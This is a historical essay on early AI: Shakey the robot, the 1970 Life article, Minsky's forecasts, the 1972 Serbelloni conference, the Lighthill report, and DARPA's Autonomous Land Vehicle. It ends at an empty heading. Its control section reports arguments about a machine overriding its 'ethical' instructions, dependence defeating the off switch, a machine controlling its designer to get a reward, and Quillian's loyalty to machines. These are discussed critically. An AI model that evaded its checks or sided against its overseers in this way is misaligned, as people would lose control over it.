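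In SRI's example, the experimenters have put a box that is not in the model in front of the door from B to C. One vision program detects that the way is blocked. Another measures the box, names it box 3 and enters it in the model as pushable, an assumption the researchers called perhaps optimistic. PLANEX, an executive program that compares the model with the plan after every action, detects that step 3 can no longer work. STRIPS had stored the plan with variables in place of particular rooms, and PLANEX finds that it also fits a route through D. Shakey drives from B to D and from D to C, goes to box 2, pushes it around another box in two straight legs, and leaves it in the doorway Shakey has just come through.

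Shakey moved only by turning and rolling straight. Its motors advanced in steps that each moved the edge of the wheel 1/32 of an inch, and the programs used these steps to estimate the vehicle's position. The estimate became less accurate with every move. When the likely error grew too large, a program took a picture of a door jamb or a corner and used it to correct the estimate. The vehicle stopped when a whisker touched something, unless the program had overridden that reflex to push an object.

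SRI wrote up this example before running it, so it shows what the design was meant to do, not a measured result. The first system could not have recovered this way because it turned a plan straight into a series of commands and never checked whether they had worked. Raphael concluded that a long plan had "virtually no chance" of success. The first system was the only complete one SRI had built when Life published its story.

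### Darrach's account of the robot

Darrach described a different task, in which a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey found the platform, pushed a ramp against it, drove up the ramp and pushed the block off. The task was real, and photographs dated 7 October 1969 on the page *1967* of the history site Cyberneticzoo show Shakey working on it.

It is less clear what Darrach saw on his visit. He put the capacity of Shakey's "brain" at more than 7 million bits. This matches the second computer, which had 192 × 1,024 words of 36 bits each, or about 7.08 million bits. The first had 64,000 words of 24 bits, or about 1.5 million. Darrach was therefore describing the new computer, but SRI had not yet finished the software for it, and for part of the changeover SRI could not use the vehicle for experiments at all. The team may have had the old demonstration working again,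 or Darrach may have combined a visit with a briefing and SRI's film about the first system.

The speed Darrach gave is hard to believe. He described Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour while he and the scientist hurried to keep up. SRI's engineers wrote, in a report that Nilsson reprints, that the robot "moves very slowly". At 1/32 of an inch per step, four miles an hour would take about 2,250 steps a second. In the discussion that Kuipers and colleagues published, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum guessed that Shakey probably never covered one kilometre in its career, a distance that would take a little over nine minutes at Darrach's speed.

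Darrach also made Shakey's planning look too quick. The only pause he timed lasted about five seconds, but Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on a very good day Shakey could form and carry out a plan "over a period of hours".

Darrach wrote that Shakey, on its way down the corridor, stopped at each open door, inspected the room and moved on until it found the platform. In February 1972, fifteen months after the article, Raphael gave nearly the same behaviour as an example of what STRIPS, Shakey's planning program, could not plan. An order to go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway requires a loop, and STRIPS produced only fixed sequences of actions. A programmer could have written the loop by hand, but then the programmer, not Shakey, would have devised the search that impressed Darrach.

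An SRI scientist told Darrach that anyone who kept moving the platform would feel hunted by an intelligent machine. But Raphael wrote in 1972 that the team had so far worked in a static environment and planned to study changing environments soon.

Darrach divided Shakey into five faculties, which he called sensation, reason, language, memory and ego. The first four correspond loosely to real programs. By "ego" he meant the executive program, which he said monitored the others and made sure they worked together. The first system's executive, which Raphael called "trivial", monitored nothing. PLANEX did check each action, but only against statements about rooms, boxes and the robot's own position and instruments. Nilsson's 1969 paper included among its open questions whether a robot could have even a simple model of its own problem-solving abilities.

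Nilsson also put "know" in quotation marks when he wrote that a robot must know the effects of its actions, to mark the word as descriptive in the sense explained earlier. Darrach took such words literally. When Shakey paused in front of the platform, Darrach got goosebumps and decided that the robot was thinking the same thing he was.

Darrach had a better case when he wrote that the ramp task would tax a lively four-year-old. It might be that hard as a puzzle. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) noted that such tasks can require quite complex planning, although people commonly think they need little skill or intelligence. But a four-year-old can also find the block under a chair, in poor light, among toys of every shape and colour. Darrach told his readers that a few more equations would let Shakey recognise a familiar face, but in early 1969 its vision programs extracted only the area of clear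 floor. Even when SRI later had a program that identified boxes and wedges in a simple room, its researchers judged their first step towards general vision to be "very small indeed".

In Life, Brad Darrach wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. But the robot could not carry its own computer, and it needed a nearly flat floor.

The phrase "first electronic person" came from a young SRI scientist whom Darrach did not name. Darrach looked for a sign that the man was joking and saw none. If "person" means someone who chooses their own ends, Shakey's design does not support the label, because an operator typed the goal and the programs chose the steps. This operational autonomy was a real achievement for 1970. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* still mentions the label with some pride, as evidence that the work had caught the public's imagination.

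Some of Darrach's errors were simple factual mistakes. He credited the founding proof about what computers can process to "Ronald Turing", meaning Alan Turing, and he misspelled the robot's name throughout. Probably no one who knew the field read the text before it went to press. In his part of the discussion that Kuipers and colleagues published, Peter Hart, one of Shakey's builders, later said that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". Hart was criticizing the article's tone and did not go through its individual claims.

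### Minsky's disputed forecast

The most quoted passage in the article is about a future machine rather than Shakey. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him, "with quiet certitude", that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have incalculable powers.

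Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him, an objection that Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both record in their histories of AI. A denial made after a forecast has failed is not strong evidence by itself, and it does not establish what Minsky did say. But there are other reasons to doubt the quotation. Darrach was careless with facts he could easily have checked. And three years earlier, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky had said that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". That forecast was also bold, but a generation is usually twenty years or more, so the printed quotation would mean that he had drastically shortened his estimate in three years.

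On the other hand, Darrach reported that he took the forecast to other AI researchers and that many called the timetable somewhat wishful. They probably would not have discussed a timetable unless Darrach had brought them one, but they heard only his version of it. The safest reading is that Minsky expected human-level machines fairly soon and said so with confidence, and that the figure of three to eight years is Darrach's report of a private conversation.

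Minsky's colleagues were hardly more cautious. Darrach wrote that they all agreed such a machine would come, and a common answer was "Give us 15 years", which meant 1985. If he reported them fairly, the charge that AI researchers of the time were too optimistic does not depend on Minsky. In a history of the field cited by Open Philanthropy (2016), Newquist offers one explanation for such optimism: the earliest researchers believed they would find out how people think within years and could then build machines to do the same.

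Darrach mentioned sceptics briefly, without naming them. He wrote that many computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". He attributed their view to their jobs, since most were engineers who worked on hardware and, he thought, were preoccupied with the mechanical side of the machines. This does not answer their objection. Engineers who knew what the machines did were well placed to judge whether "autonomy" was the right word in 1970, though less well placed to judge what programs might do decades later.

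Darrach printed a weak case for autonomy. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, told him that any system that does one thing after another has free will, because it has more options than it can use and must choose among them. Ossorio said that both people and computers are such systems. By this test, the tortoise Elsie had free will when it left one lamp for another. Selecting among options is part of what people mean by free will, but Ossorio's definition leaves out where the standard of selection comes from, which is how operational and personal autonomy differ.

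### The arguments about control

The second half of the article contains several arguments about control, which are better than the reporting on the robot. Some are in Minsky's words, and others are in Darrach's summary of what he heard at Project MAC, the MIT laboratory where Minsky worked.

Darrach observed that American telephone and power networks, airlines, food distribution and government offices already depended so heavily on computers that disconnecting them would cause disruption and perhaps complete breakdown. He expected this dependence to grow as economic planners, and then the Defense Department, handed decisions to computers for efficiency and speed. People would transfer power gradually because each step was convenient, even if no machine wanted it.

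Minsky said there was no guarantee that the machines would decide in people's interest unless people provided one, and that this would be hard, since people have not managed to guarantee that their own decisions serve their interests. A programmer could make a computer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, Darrach continued, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably also write one that countermanded these "ethical" instructions. He added that this need not involve malice, only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

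Wiener warned of a machine that carries out its instructions too literally, while Darrach warned of one that is given a task and a check on that task, and finds a way round the check. Darrach did not explain why it would do so, but he came closest with the example of a computer, in charge of the economy or nuclear defences, that rates its own efficiency above its ethical obligation. The example suggests that a machine pursuing efficiency has a reason to get past an ethical test that only stands in its way, but if the test is part of the machine's goal, removing it would work against that goal. The argument is therefore a good one against safety rules added from outside, but much weaker against a machine whose goal already includes human welfare, though it does not show how to build such a machine.

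The article's argument about self-improvement starts from work by Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, and Feigenbaum. They had grown tired of writing a new program for each problem in chemistry and were trying to give a computer general rules for writing the programs itself. Lederberg believed the method would work in any field. Minsky's colleagues reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would lead fairly soon to one able to design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky said. This is essentially Good's intelligence explosion, though Darrach did not mention Good, and it has the same gap. Success at writing chemistry programs does not show that each new machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

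The strongest argument in the article is Minsky's answer to the obvious remedy of pulling the plug. He said that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would then have the United States at their mercy. Unlike Good's warning of the same year about a machine that picks its own operators, Minsky's argument doesn't require the machine to manoeuvre or have superhuman intelligence. Even if the machine is passive, its operators leave it running because stopping it would hurt them more, at least in the short term.

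A country could limit the disruption by keeping older systems in reserve, although it would have to pay for them and keep people in practice. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proposed the more basic step of solving the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. The telephone network, one of Darrach's examples, shows why that is difficult. Nobody had decided on a particular day to make it dependent on computers, so there was no obvious moment to demand a solution first.

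Minsky said that if the computers got control, people might never regain it and would survive only as long as the machines tolerated them. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He told Darrach that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, and that people there did not seem to understand.

The Pentagon funded Shakey. *Research on Intelligent Automata* (Nilsson, 1970) reports on work under a single ARPA contract worth $492,677. SRI's original 1965 proposal had offered the robot for "reconnaissance applications", Hart recalled, and a visiting general once asked whether the team could mount a 36-inch blade on it.

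Darrach ended with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory. He considered Quillian one of the best-balanced men in the field and hoped for reassurance from him. Quillian said he hoped that people and the ultimate machines would work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, people might have to choose sides, and he knew which he would choose: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

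Quillian's remark is an early statement in favour of succession by a researcher in the field, and it differs in kind from everything else in the article. Minsky's remarks are about what might happen, so evidence can count for or against them, while Quillian's is about what would deserve loyalty if it did happen. Quillian also assumes that the machines would be a form of life. Someone could accept that the medium doesn't matter and still ask whether a very capable machine has experiences or interests that would make it worth siding with. The few lines of Quillian's that Darrach printed don't discuss this.

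### What later writers kept

Popular histories have repeated parts of Darrach's description of the robot as fact. History-Computer retells the ramp task in nearly his words, including the charge up the slope, and repeats the claim that Shakey was capable of far more sophisticated routines. Engadget (2014) still called Shakey's new computer and revised software a "brain upgrade".

Minsky's forecast has outlasted the robot story, mostly as a warning against believing AI researchers. *Marvin Minsky*, on the website Boys Who Cried AI, lists it as a failed prediction with an arrival date of 1978 and blames the failure on methods that did not scale as expected. It does not mention that Minsky disputed the quotation. *This week in The History of AI*, a blog entry, presents the forecast as a milestone and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Neither the 1978 date nor the dog comes from Minsky. Darrach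 gave a range of years ending in 1978.

Used this way, the article is evidence about timetables, and fairly weak evidence because the key figure is disputed. The missed date does not affect Minsky's argument about the off switch, which depends on how much a country relies on its computers, not on when they match people.

*Life* reports Minsky as saying that if computers got control, people would be lucky to end up as pets. *American Heritage* has him saying in 1967 that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", and presents this as cockiness. Minsky may have made both remarks. If they are versions of the same one, somebody turned an argument into a forecast by removing the condition and adding a deadline.

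## The 1972 Serbelloni conference and the Lighthill report

In August 1970, three months before Life published its article on Shakey, Donald Michie approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a conference on the dangers of machine intelligence. Michie directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University. The foundation agreed, and ten men met at its conference centre, the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers.

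In the same months, the mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing AI for the Science Research Council, which had helped pay for Michie's department. His verdict was harsh, and Powell argues that the threat to funding helps explain why the men at Lake Como listed serious dangers and then put off acting on them.

### From responsibility to implications

Michie first planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". His April 1971 summary of the subject listed only threats: lost jobs, damage to people's picture of their own intellect, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad ones. Powell considers this a significant change. A discussion of implications can consist of forecasts, including optimistic ones, without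 addressing what researchers ought to do, which a discussion of responsibility would require.

Most of the guests worked in Michie's field. John McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Alan Robinson from Syracuse and Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but McCarthy had left for Stanford in 1962.) Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had spent five years at ARPA, the agency that funded Shakey. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor".

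Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie insisted she was a "bona fide member" of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the proceedings. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Michie's choice of reading was just as narrow. He included a paper on the ultraintelligent machine by I. J. Good, a close friend since their time at Bletchley Park. This gave the idea of an intelligence explosion a documented influence on an early meeting on AI risk. Powell names Norbert Wiener's 1960 article among the relevant works Michie left out. Two of the papers he included, one by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and one by Green, were technical and did not discuss society.

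Michie won over the foundation with a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had recently left Edinburgh for Bristol. Gregory argued that inventions do harm in ways nobody is watching for. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and residents fell ill. He also argued that whether to have a machine act as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by adding up outcomes. Gregory did not attend the conference at Lake Como, and the participants made little use of this part of his argument.

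### What the group feared

Green's outline lists the risks. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Autonomous networks might run cities without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs", or let a democracy become tyrannical by giving it better ways to detect, persuade and coerce its citizens. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

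A full argument survives only for the risk from city networks. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) argued that ordinary computing would in any case link the systems for telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking and hospitals. Planning and decision-making programs developed for robots in space or under the sea would then be adopted in these networks. City dwellers might come to depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control. Minsky and his colleagues had described a similar dependence to *Life* magazine, but Michie also explained how autonomy would enter the networks, as a by-product of research with different aims.

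Most of the proposed remedies were technical, and no one proposed limiting the research. Michie listed audits of computer programs, research on programs that understand other programs, and programs that teach people to use intelligent systems. The group did consider a role for government in dealing with the megalomaniacs, and Green's outline suggests that the state might monitor access to large databases.

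In the conclusion they signed, the ten men acknowledged increasingly important social consequences but said that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". In *Life*, Minsky and Papert had wanted the problem of control solved first.

### Sixty-seven opinions

At the villa, Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. It asked how many years, on a scale from five to fifty, it would take for machines to approach adult human intelligence and for the research to produce significant industrial benefits. It also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, be unaffected or "atrophy", and how large the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was. According to Powell, Michie used the same survey to poll 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field and published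 the results in Nature.

Michie plotted the answers about dates on a graph. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years (1992), 50 years (2022) and more than 50 years. Most expected human culture to be enhanced. Of those who answered the question about takeover, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

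The researchers Darrach found for the Life article commonly answered 15 years, but most of the larger group polled two years later expected to wait far longer. The short forecasts were more newsworthy, and they may have been a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. A substantial minority of specialists were already worried about takeover in 1972.

The question did not attach a probability to the date, which limits what anyone can conclude from the numbers. A respondent who gave human-level machines a 10 per cent chance by 1992, 50 per cent by 2022 and 90 per cent by 2072 could reasonably have chosen 20 years, 50 years or more, depending on how she read the question. Modern surveys specify the probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the date by which machine-learning researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50 per cent chance. It also includes a repeat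 survey of people from an earlier study, whose aggregate answer had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the panel was too small to show that the change was more than chance. Michie's two questionnaires at the villa were a rough version of this kind of repeat survey.

Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In aggregate, they forecast an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, they put the even-chance date at 2116. Michie asked his question in only one form, so he could not have detected such an effect of wording. He also did not explain how he chose the 67 people or how many others had declined to answer.

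Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This result isn't comparable with the half of Michie's respondents who did not think the risk of takeover negligible, because machines could take over without killing anyone, and "substantial" might mean 5 per cent to one person and 40 per cent to another.

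Powell has a more basic objection, which also applies to the modern surveys. She thinks quantified forecasts drew attention away from the questions political scientists or philosophers would have asked and towards extreme outcomes in the distant future. Computer scientists had some expertise on how fast their programs were improving, but no particular expertise on whether culture would atrophy.

### Lighthill's case against "building robots"

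Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid flow. He had never worked in AI, and the Science Research Council said it wanted an unbiased outsider. The council also had to decide whether to fund an expensive American computer that Edinburgh was pressing for. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems.

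Lighthill spent about two months on the survey and dated it July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and comments from four other scientists.

The survey divides AI into three categories. Category A is advanced automation, in which a machine replaces people at a specific job such as reading handwriting or assembling a product. Category C is the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers test a model of part of the brain against experimental data. Category B lies between them, and the letter stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device or program that imitates human abilities without doing useful work. His definition therefore included chess programs but excluded factory machines like the Unimate.

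Lighthill's argument depends heavily on these definitions. Automation could be judged by its usefulness to customers and brain research against laboratory data, but he judged robot building only by what it contributed to the other two, and he found that it contributed little. Programs needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and coordinating a mechanical hand with a camera was hard even at the level of an octopus.

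His general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A robot that can choose among 10 actions at each step has 100 possible plans of two steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further. Programs succeed by using knowledge to rule out possibilities. Michie's article in Nature gives figures for DENDRAL, a program by Lederberg, Feigenbaum and others that works out the structure of molecules. One of the ethers it analysed has 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL used stored chemical theory and data from a mass spectrometer to reduce these to 22,366, and one more kind of measurement left a single candidate.

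Lighthill and Michie both admired DENDRAL but drew opposite conclusions from it. Lighthill thought it worked because people had put in detailed knowledge of chemistry, and he took this as evidence for specialised automation and against any general science of intelligence. He said the same of chess programs, in which "the intelligence contribution is human". Arthur Samuel had made much the same argument against Wiener, but Michie thought Samuel's own checkers program had discredited its cruder forms. Michie also thought that how a program should store and use knowledge was a general question, since it came up in chemistry, vision and robotics.

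Lighthill was right about the programs of 1972 and that general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. But he wrongly expected AI to break up into its applications as a result. General learning methods later succeeded at handwriting recognition, which he had called completely out of reach, and at ordinary speech and translation.

Lighthill also cited the field's own bold claims, which had helped it win funding, as a reason to cut that funding off. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that AI was another step in evolution, that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared these letters with the failed promises of the 1950s and 1960s.

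### The replies, the debate and the money

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research into the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Michie compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel. Engineers use wind tunnels to test aerodynamics, a theory that covers both aircraft and birds, not to link aircraft design with the study of birds. McCarthy similarly argued in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving independent of its uses and of the form it takes in living things.

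These replies expose a flaw in the three categories, but they do not show that the basic research was going well. McCarthy himself complained that too many researchers made a computer do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He also conceded that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

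Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had founded the Edinburgh department with Michie and Gregory, took a different view from Michie. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) places him firmly on Lighthill's side because he valued AI mainly for what it revealed about human thought. But in his printed comment, Longuet-Higgins also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research. He ended by warning that if automation developed without regard to the science of the mind, the results would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society". This warning was similar to the fears raised at Lake Como.

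In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, presents the debate as being about whether the dream of humanoid robots was fading. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), compare chess in AI to the fruit fly in genetics, as a simple case for experiments, and he planned to ask whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. He also argued that human-level machines might take a long time, so 25 years without them did not amount to failure. Lighthill had speculated in his report that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children, and McCarthy thought it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist review AI.

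Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the report. Williams (2024) calls the following years "a lean time" and records that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, which is hard to reconcile with so small a staff. Edinburgh's troubles also had other causes. Bushell describes quarrels over administration and access to computers that had begun before the report, and in 1974 the university put Michie in a separate unit.

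The report's effect outside Britain is less certain. Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames it for a drastic reduction in AI funding across the world in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). But the Science Research Council controlled only British grants, and the far larger American effort depended on ARPA. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the idea of a first "AI winter" altogether.

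### Whether 1972 was too early

Powell's strongest claim is that the Serbelloni group was "disingenuous" in saying that the time had not come to speculate about AI's effects on society. Its members may instead not have known what was coming or what to do about it.

It is doubtful that McCarthy used the words "too early to speculate". Powell takes the quotation from a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who also wrote that McCarthy refused to attend. Powell shows that he did attend, as an expert speaker, so Boden is not a reliable source here. McCarthy's planned talk is better evidence, and it is full of speculation. He thought that programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred, because the fundamental discoveries were still to come. He wanted to postpone policy decisions because he reasoned that anyone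 who understood intelligence well enough to build it would know much more about the consequences of each policy, and could also ask the machine.

Powell is right that this position itself rests on confident speculation. But McCarthy had set out the same view to Michie privately two months before the meeting, with no funder to impress, along with his doubts about whether the conference was worth holding. Listing possible dangers is also consistent with being unsure what to do about them. The wide spread of answers in Michie's poll suggests that the uncertainty was real.

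Funding explains some of the evidence better. Michie knew about Lighthill's review well before the meeting, and the benefits of machine intelligence were added to the agenda while he was defending his department. Yet he was the participant who least wanted to drop the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little interest. He also tried to arrange conferences in Greece for 1974, 1975 and 1976, and invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. The colleagues who lost interest mostly worked in America or for companies, and Lighthill had no power over their budgets, so "disingenuous" is too strong, at least for McCarthy. Powell notes, however, that government money for basic research was shrinking in the United States too, and she leaves the participants' motives to further research.

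McCarthy's argument for waiting was sincere but weak. If human-level machines might arrive in five years, and working out how to control them might take ten, uncertainty is a reason to start at once. He also assumed that people would understand intelligence before they built it, although he himself described another route, in which a machine improves itself in ways its makers do not follow. He warned that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him, though he considered the attempts of 1972 too primitive to be dangerous. The field later moved much closer to the route he described. Engineers train today's neural networks without fully understanding what the networks have learned, so the understanding McCarthy was waiting for did not come first.

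### Weizenbaum's objection

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, attacked his colleagues in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. While Lighthill had argued about what computers could do, Weizenbaum argued that they ought not to do some things even if they can, such as judging court cases or treating psychiatric patients, because this work requires an understanding that comes only from living a human life. He also accused AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to question their effect on humanity.

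The accusation was partly unfair, because some of those researchers had met at the Serbelloni conference to discuss that issue, and Michie had put a 1972 paper by Weizenbaum on the reading list. But in that paper Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers relies on computer scientists to protect everyone else. A conference with nine specialists and one banker is weak evidence against his complaint.

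In his review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He thought that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though computer science could not yet do this. This engages with Weizenbaum's argument because it judges the program by its results for the patient. Weizenbaum would reply that a patient is owed something besides a cure, and Gregory had made much the same point about the machine judge. McCarthy's position is more convincing for therapy, where patients can say whether they feel better, than for a court, where people disagree about what a good result is.

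Michie wrote that a scientist who believes, as he did, that reason and technology are on balance forces for good "will react against Weizenbaum's demagogy". This belief explains why he disliked the book, but someone can share it and still want to keep technology out of the courtroom. The two men were still at odds in 1984, when they argued about AI on British television. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, thought the programme was dreadful and that neither man had used his time effectively.

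## The Autonomous Land Vehicle and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of courtrooms and psychiatric clinics. In October 1983 DARPA, the defence agency that had paid for Shakey, proposed giving them a much larger part in war. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), set out a five-year research programme, costing about $600 million, that would develop an autonomous vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* advised the Pentagon on using the results. Joshua Lederberg, whose work on programs that write programs had appeared in the Life article, led the task force behind it.

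### What DARPA planned

DARPA defined autonomous systems as "true robotic devices" that sense and interpret their surroundings, plan, start actions, and communicate with people or other machines. People would still supply the goals, so their autonomy was operational. The definition was broad enough to include cruise missiles and some factory robots.

The possible missions for a land vehicle ranged from carrying ammunition to delivering weapons, but DARPA used a scout as its detailed example. The scout would travel up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, planning its route from a digital map and correcting it from landmarks. On arrival it would look for targets and report what it found. *failsafe computing*, a press article about the programme, described the vehicle as an unmanned tank that could fire weapons without human guidance. DARPA did envisage "completely autonomous" vehicles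 on attack missions on the first page of its plan, but it never specified how the land vehicle would choose what to shoot at.

The computers the scout needed did not exist. DARPA estimated that the scout's vision programs would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional machines managed 30 to 40 million. The whole system also had to fit into 15 cubic feet. DARPA planned to develop the computers and the vehicle at the same time, and expected the vehicle's needs to speed up work on the computers.

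### How the vehicle found the road

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver. It was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a colour video camera and a laser scanner at the front. The vehicle's engineers explain its vision system in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987).

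The camera supplied separate red, green and blue images of each scene. The engineers had noticed that the tarmac was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so for each pixel the program subtracted the blue value from the red and halved the result. For example, a tarmac pixel with a red value of 90 and a blue value of 110 gives −10, while a dirt pixel with values of 130 and 80 gives 25. With a threshold anywhere between those results, the program labels the first pixel as road and the second as something else.

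Because a fixed threshold would fail when the light changed, the program calculated a new one for each image from a sample of pixels expected to be road. It chose these pixels by working out where the road outline from the previous image should now appear, given how far the vehicle had moved and turned. This worked well as long as the previous outline was right and no large patch of dirt or shadow lay inside it.

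The program then traced the border of the road, chose up to ten points on each side, and used each point's angle below the horizontal to calculate its distance, much as Shakey's programs had. The simplest version assumed flat ground and a level vehicle. If the camera is 3 metres up and a point lies 10 degrees below the horizontal, it is 17 metres away. If the vehicle's body rocks forward by 2 degrees, the same point appears to lie only 8 degrees down, and the program calculates a distance of 21 metres.

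The laser scanner swept the ground ahead with a beam whose strength varied in a regular pattern. The shift in the returning pattern gave the distance to the surface that reflected it. These distances showed where obstacles were, and Martin's engineers found that the same measurements could be used to pick out the road. A navigation program joined the road edges from successive images into a path, and another program used feedback to keep the vehicle on it.

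One cycle of the video program took just over two seconds. In that time, the vehicle would cover 11 metres at 20 km/h and 33 metres at the 60 km/h in DARPA's plan.

### The demonstrations of 1985 to 1987

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describe the demonstrations and the pressure they put on the engineers. Combined with the figures from Turk and colleagues, their account gives these results:

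| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | Passed a test that required 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp curve |
| June 1986 | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, including a bend that was almost a hairpin |
| October 1986 | Up to 20 km/h on a clear road; steered round obstacles in a separate run |
| November 1987 | Top speed 20 km/h and average 14 km/h; steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

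The rules of the first test were lenient, allowing the vehicle to drive a quarter of the distance without its vision system, which it used for 870 of the 1,016 metres. By November 1987 it was exceeding the required average speed by 4 km/h. Even so, its top speed, reached on a paved road, was a third of the 60 km/h in DARPA's plan. It came closest to the planned scout in the summer of 1987, when a team from the company Hughes had it cross open country on a route that its own software had chosen from a digital map. Roland and Shiman call this a first for any autonomous vehicle.

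Ordinary changes in the surroundings caused much of the trouble. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the tarmac, and in autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. Shadows and fresh repairs could also cause errors. At Carnegie Mellon University, another DARPA-funded group was working on the same problem with black-and-white cameras, and its software sometimes identified tree trunks as roads. Martin's engineers realised early on that no single road-following program would work in all conditions.

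The demonstrations also narrowed the research. DARPA invited the press, and a public failure could have reduced support for the programme in Congress, so Martin chose software that would reliably pass the next test. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, and its developers could not even test it in a car park. DARPA dropped the milestones after a review in November 1987 and cancelled the project the following April.

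Roland and Shiman add that the Army had shown little interest, and that one officer thought the vehicle was too easy a target because it was huge, slow and white. Leighty and Lane describe a partnership between DARPA and the Army's tank command, which was to build DARPA's technology into demonstrations for military users. Both accounts can be true, since a research command may want to experiment with robots long before anyone in the Army has a use for them.

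### The objections of 1984

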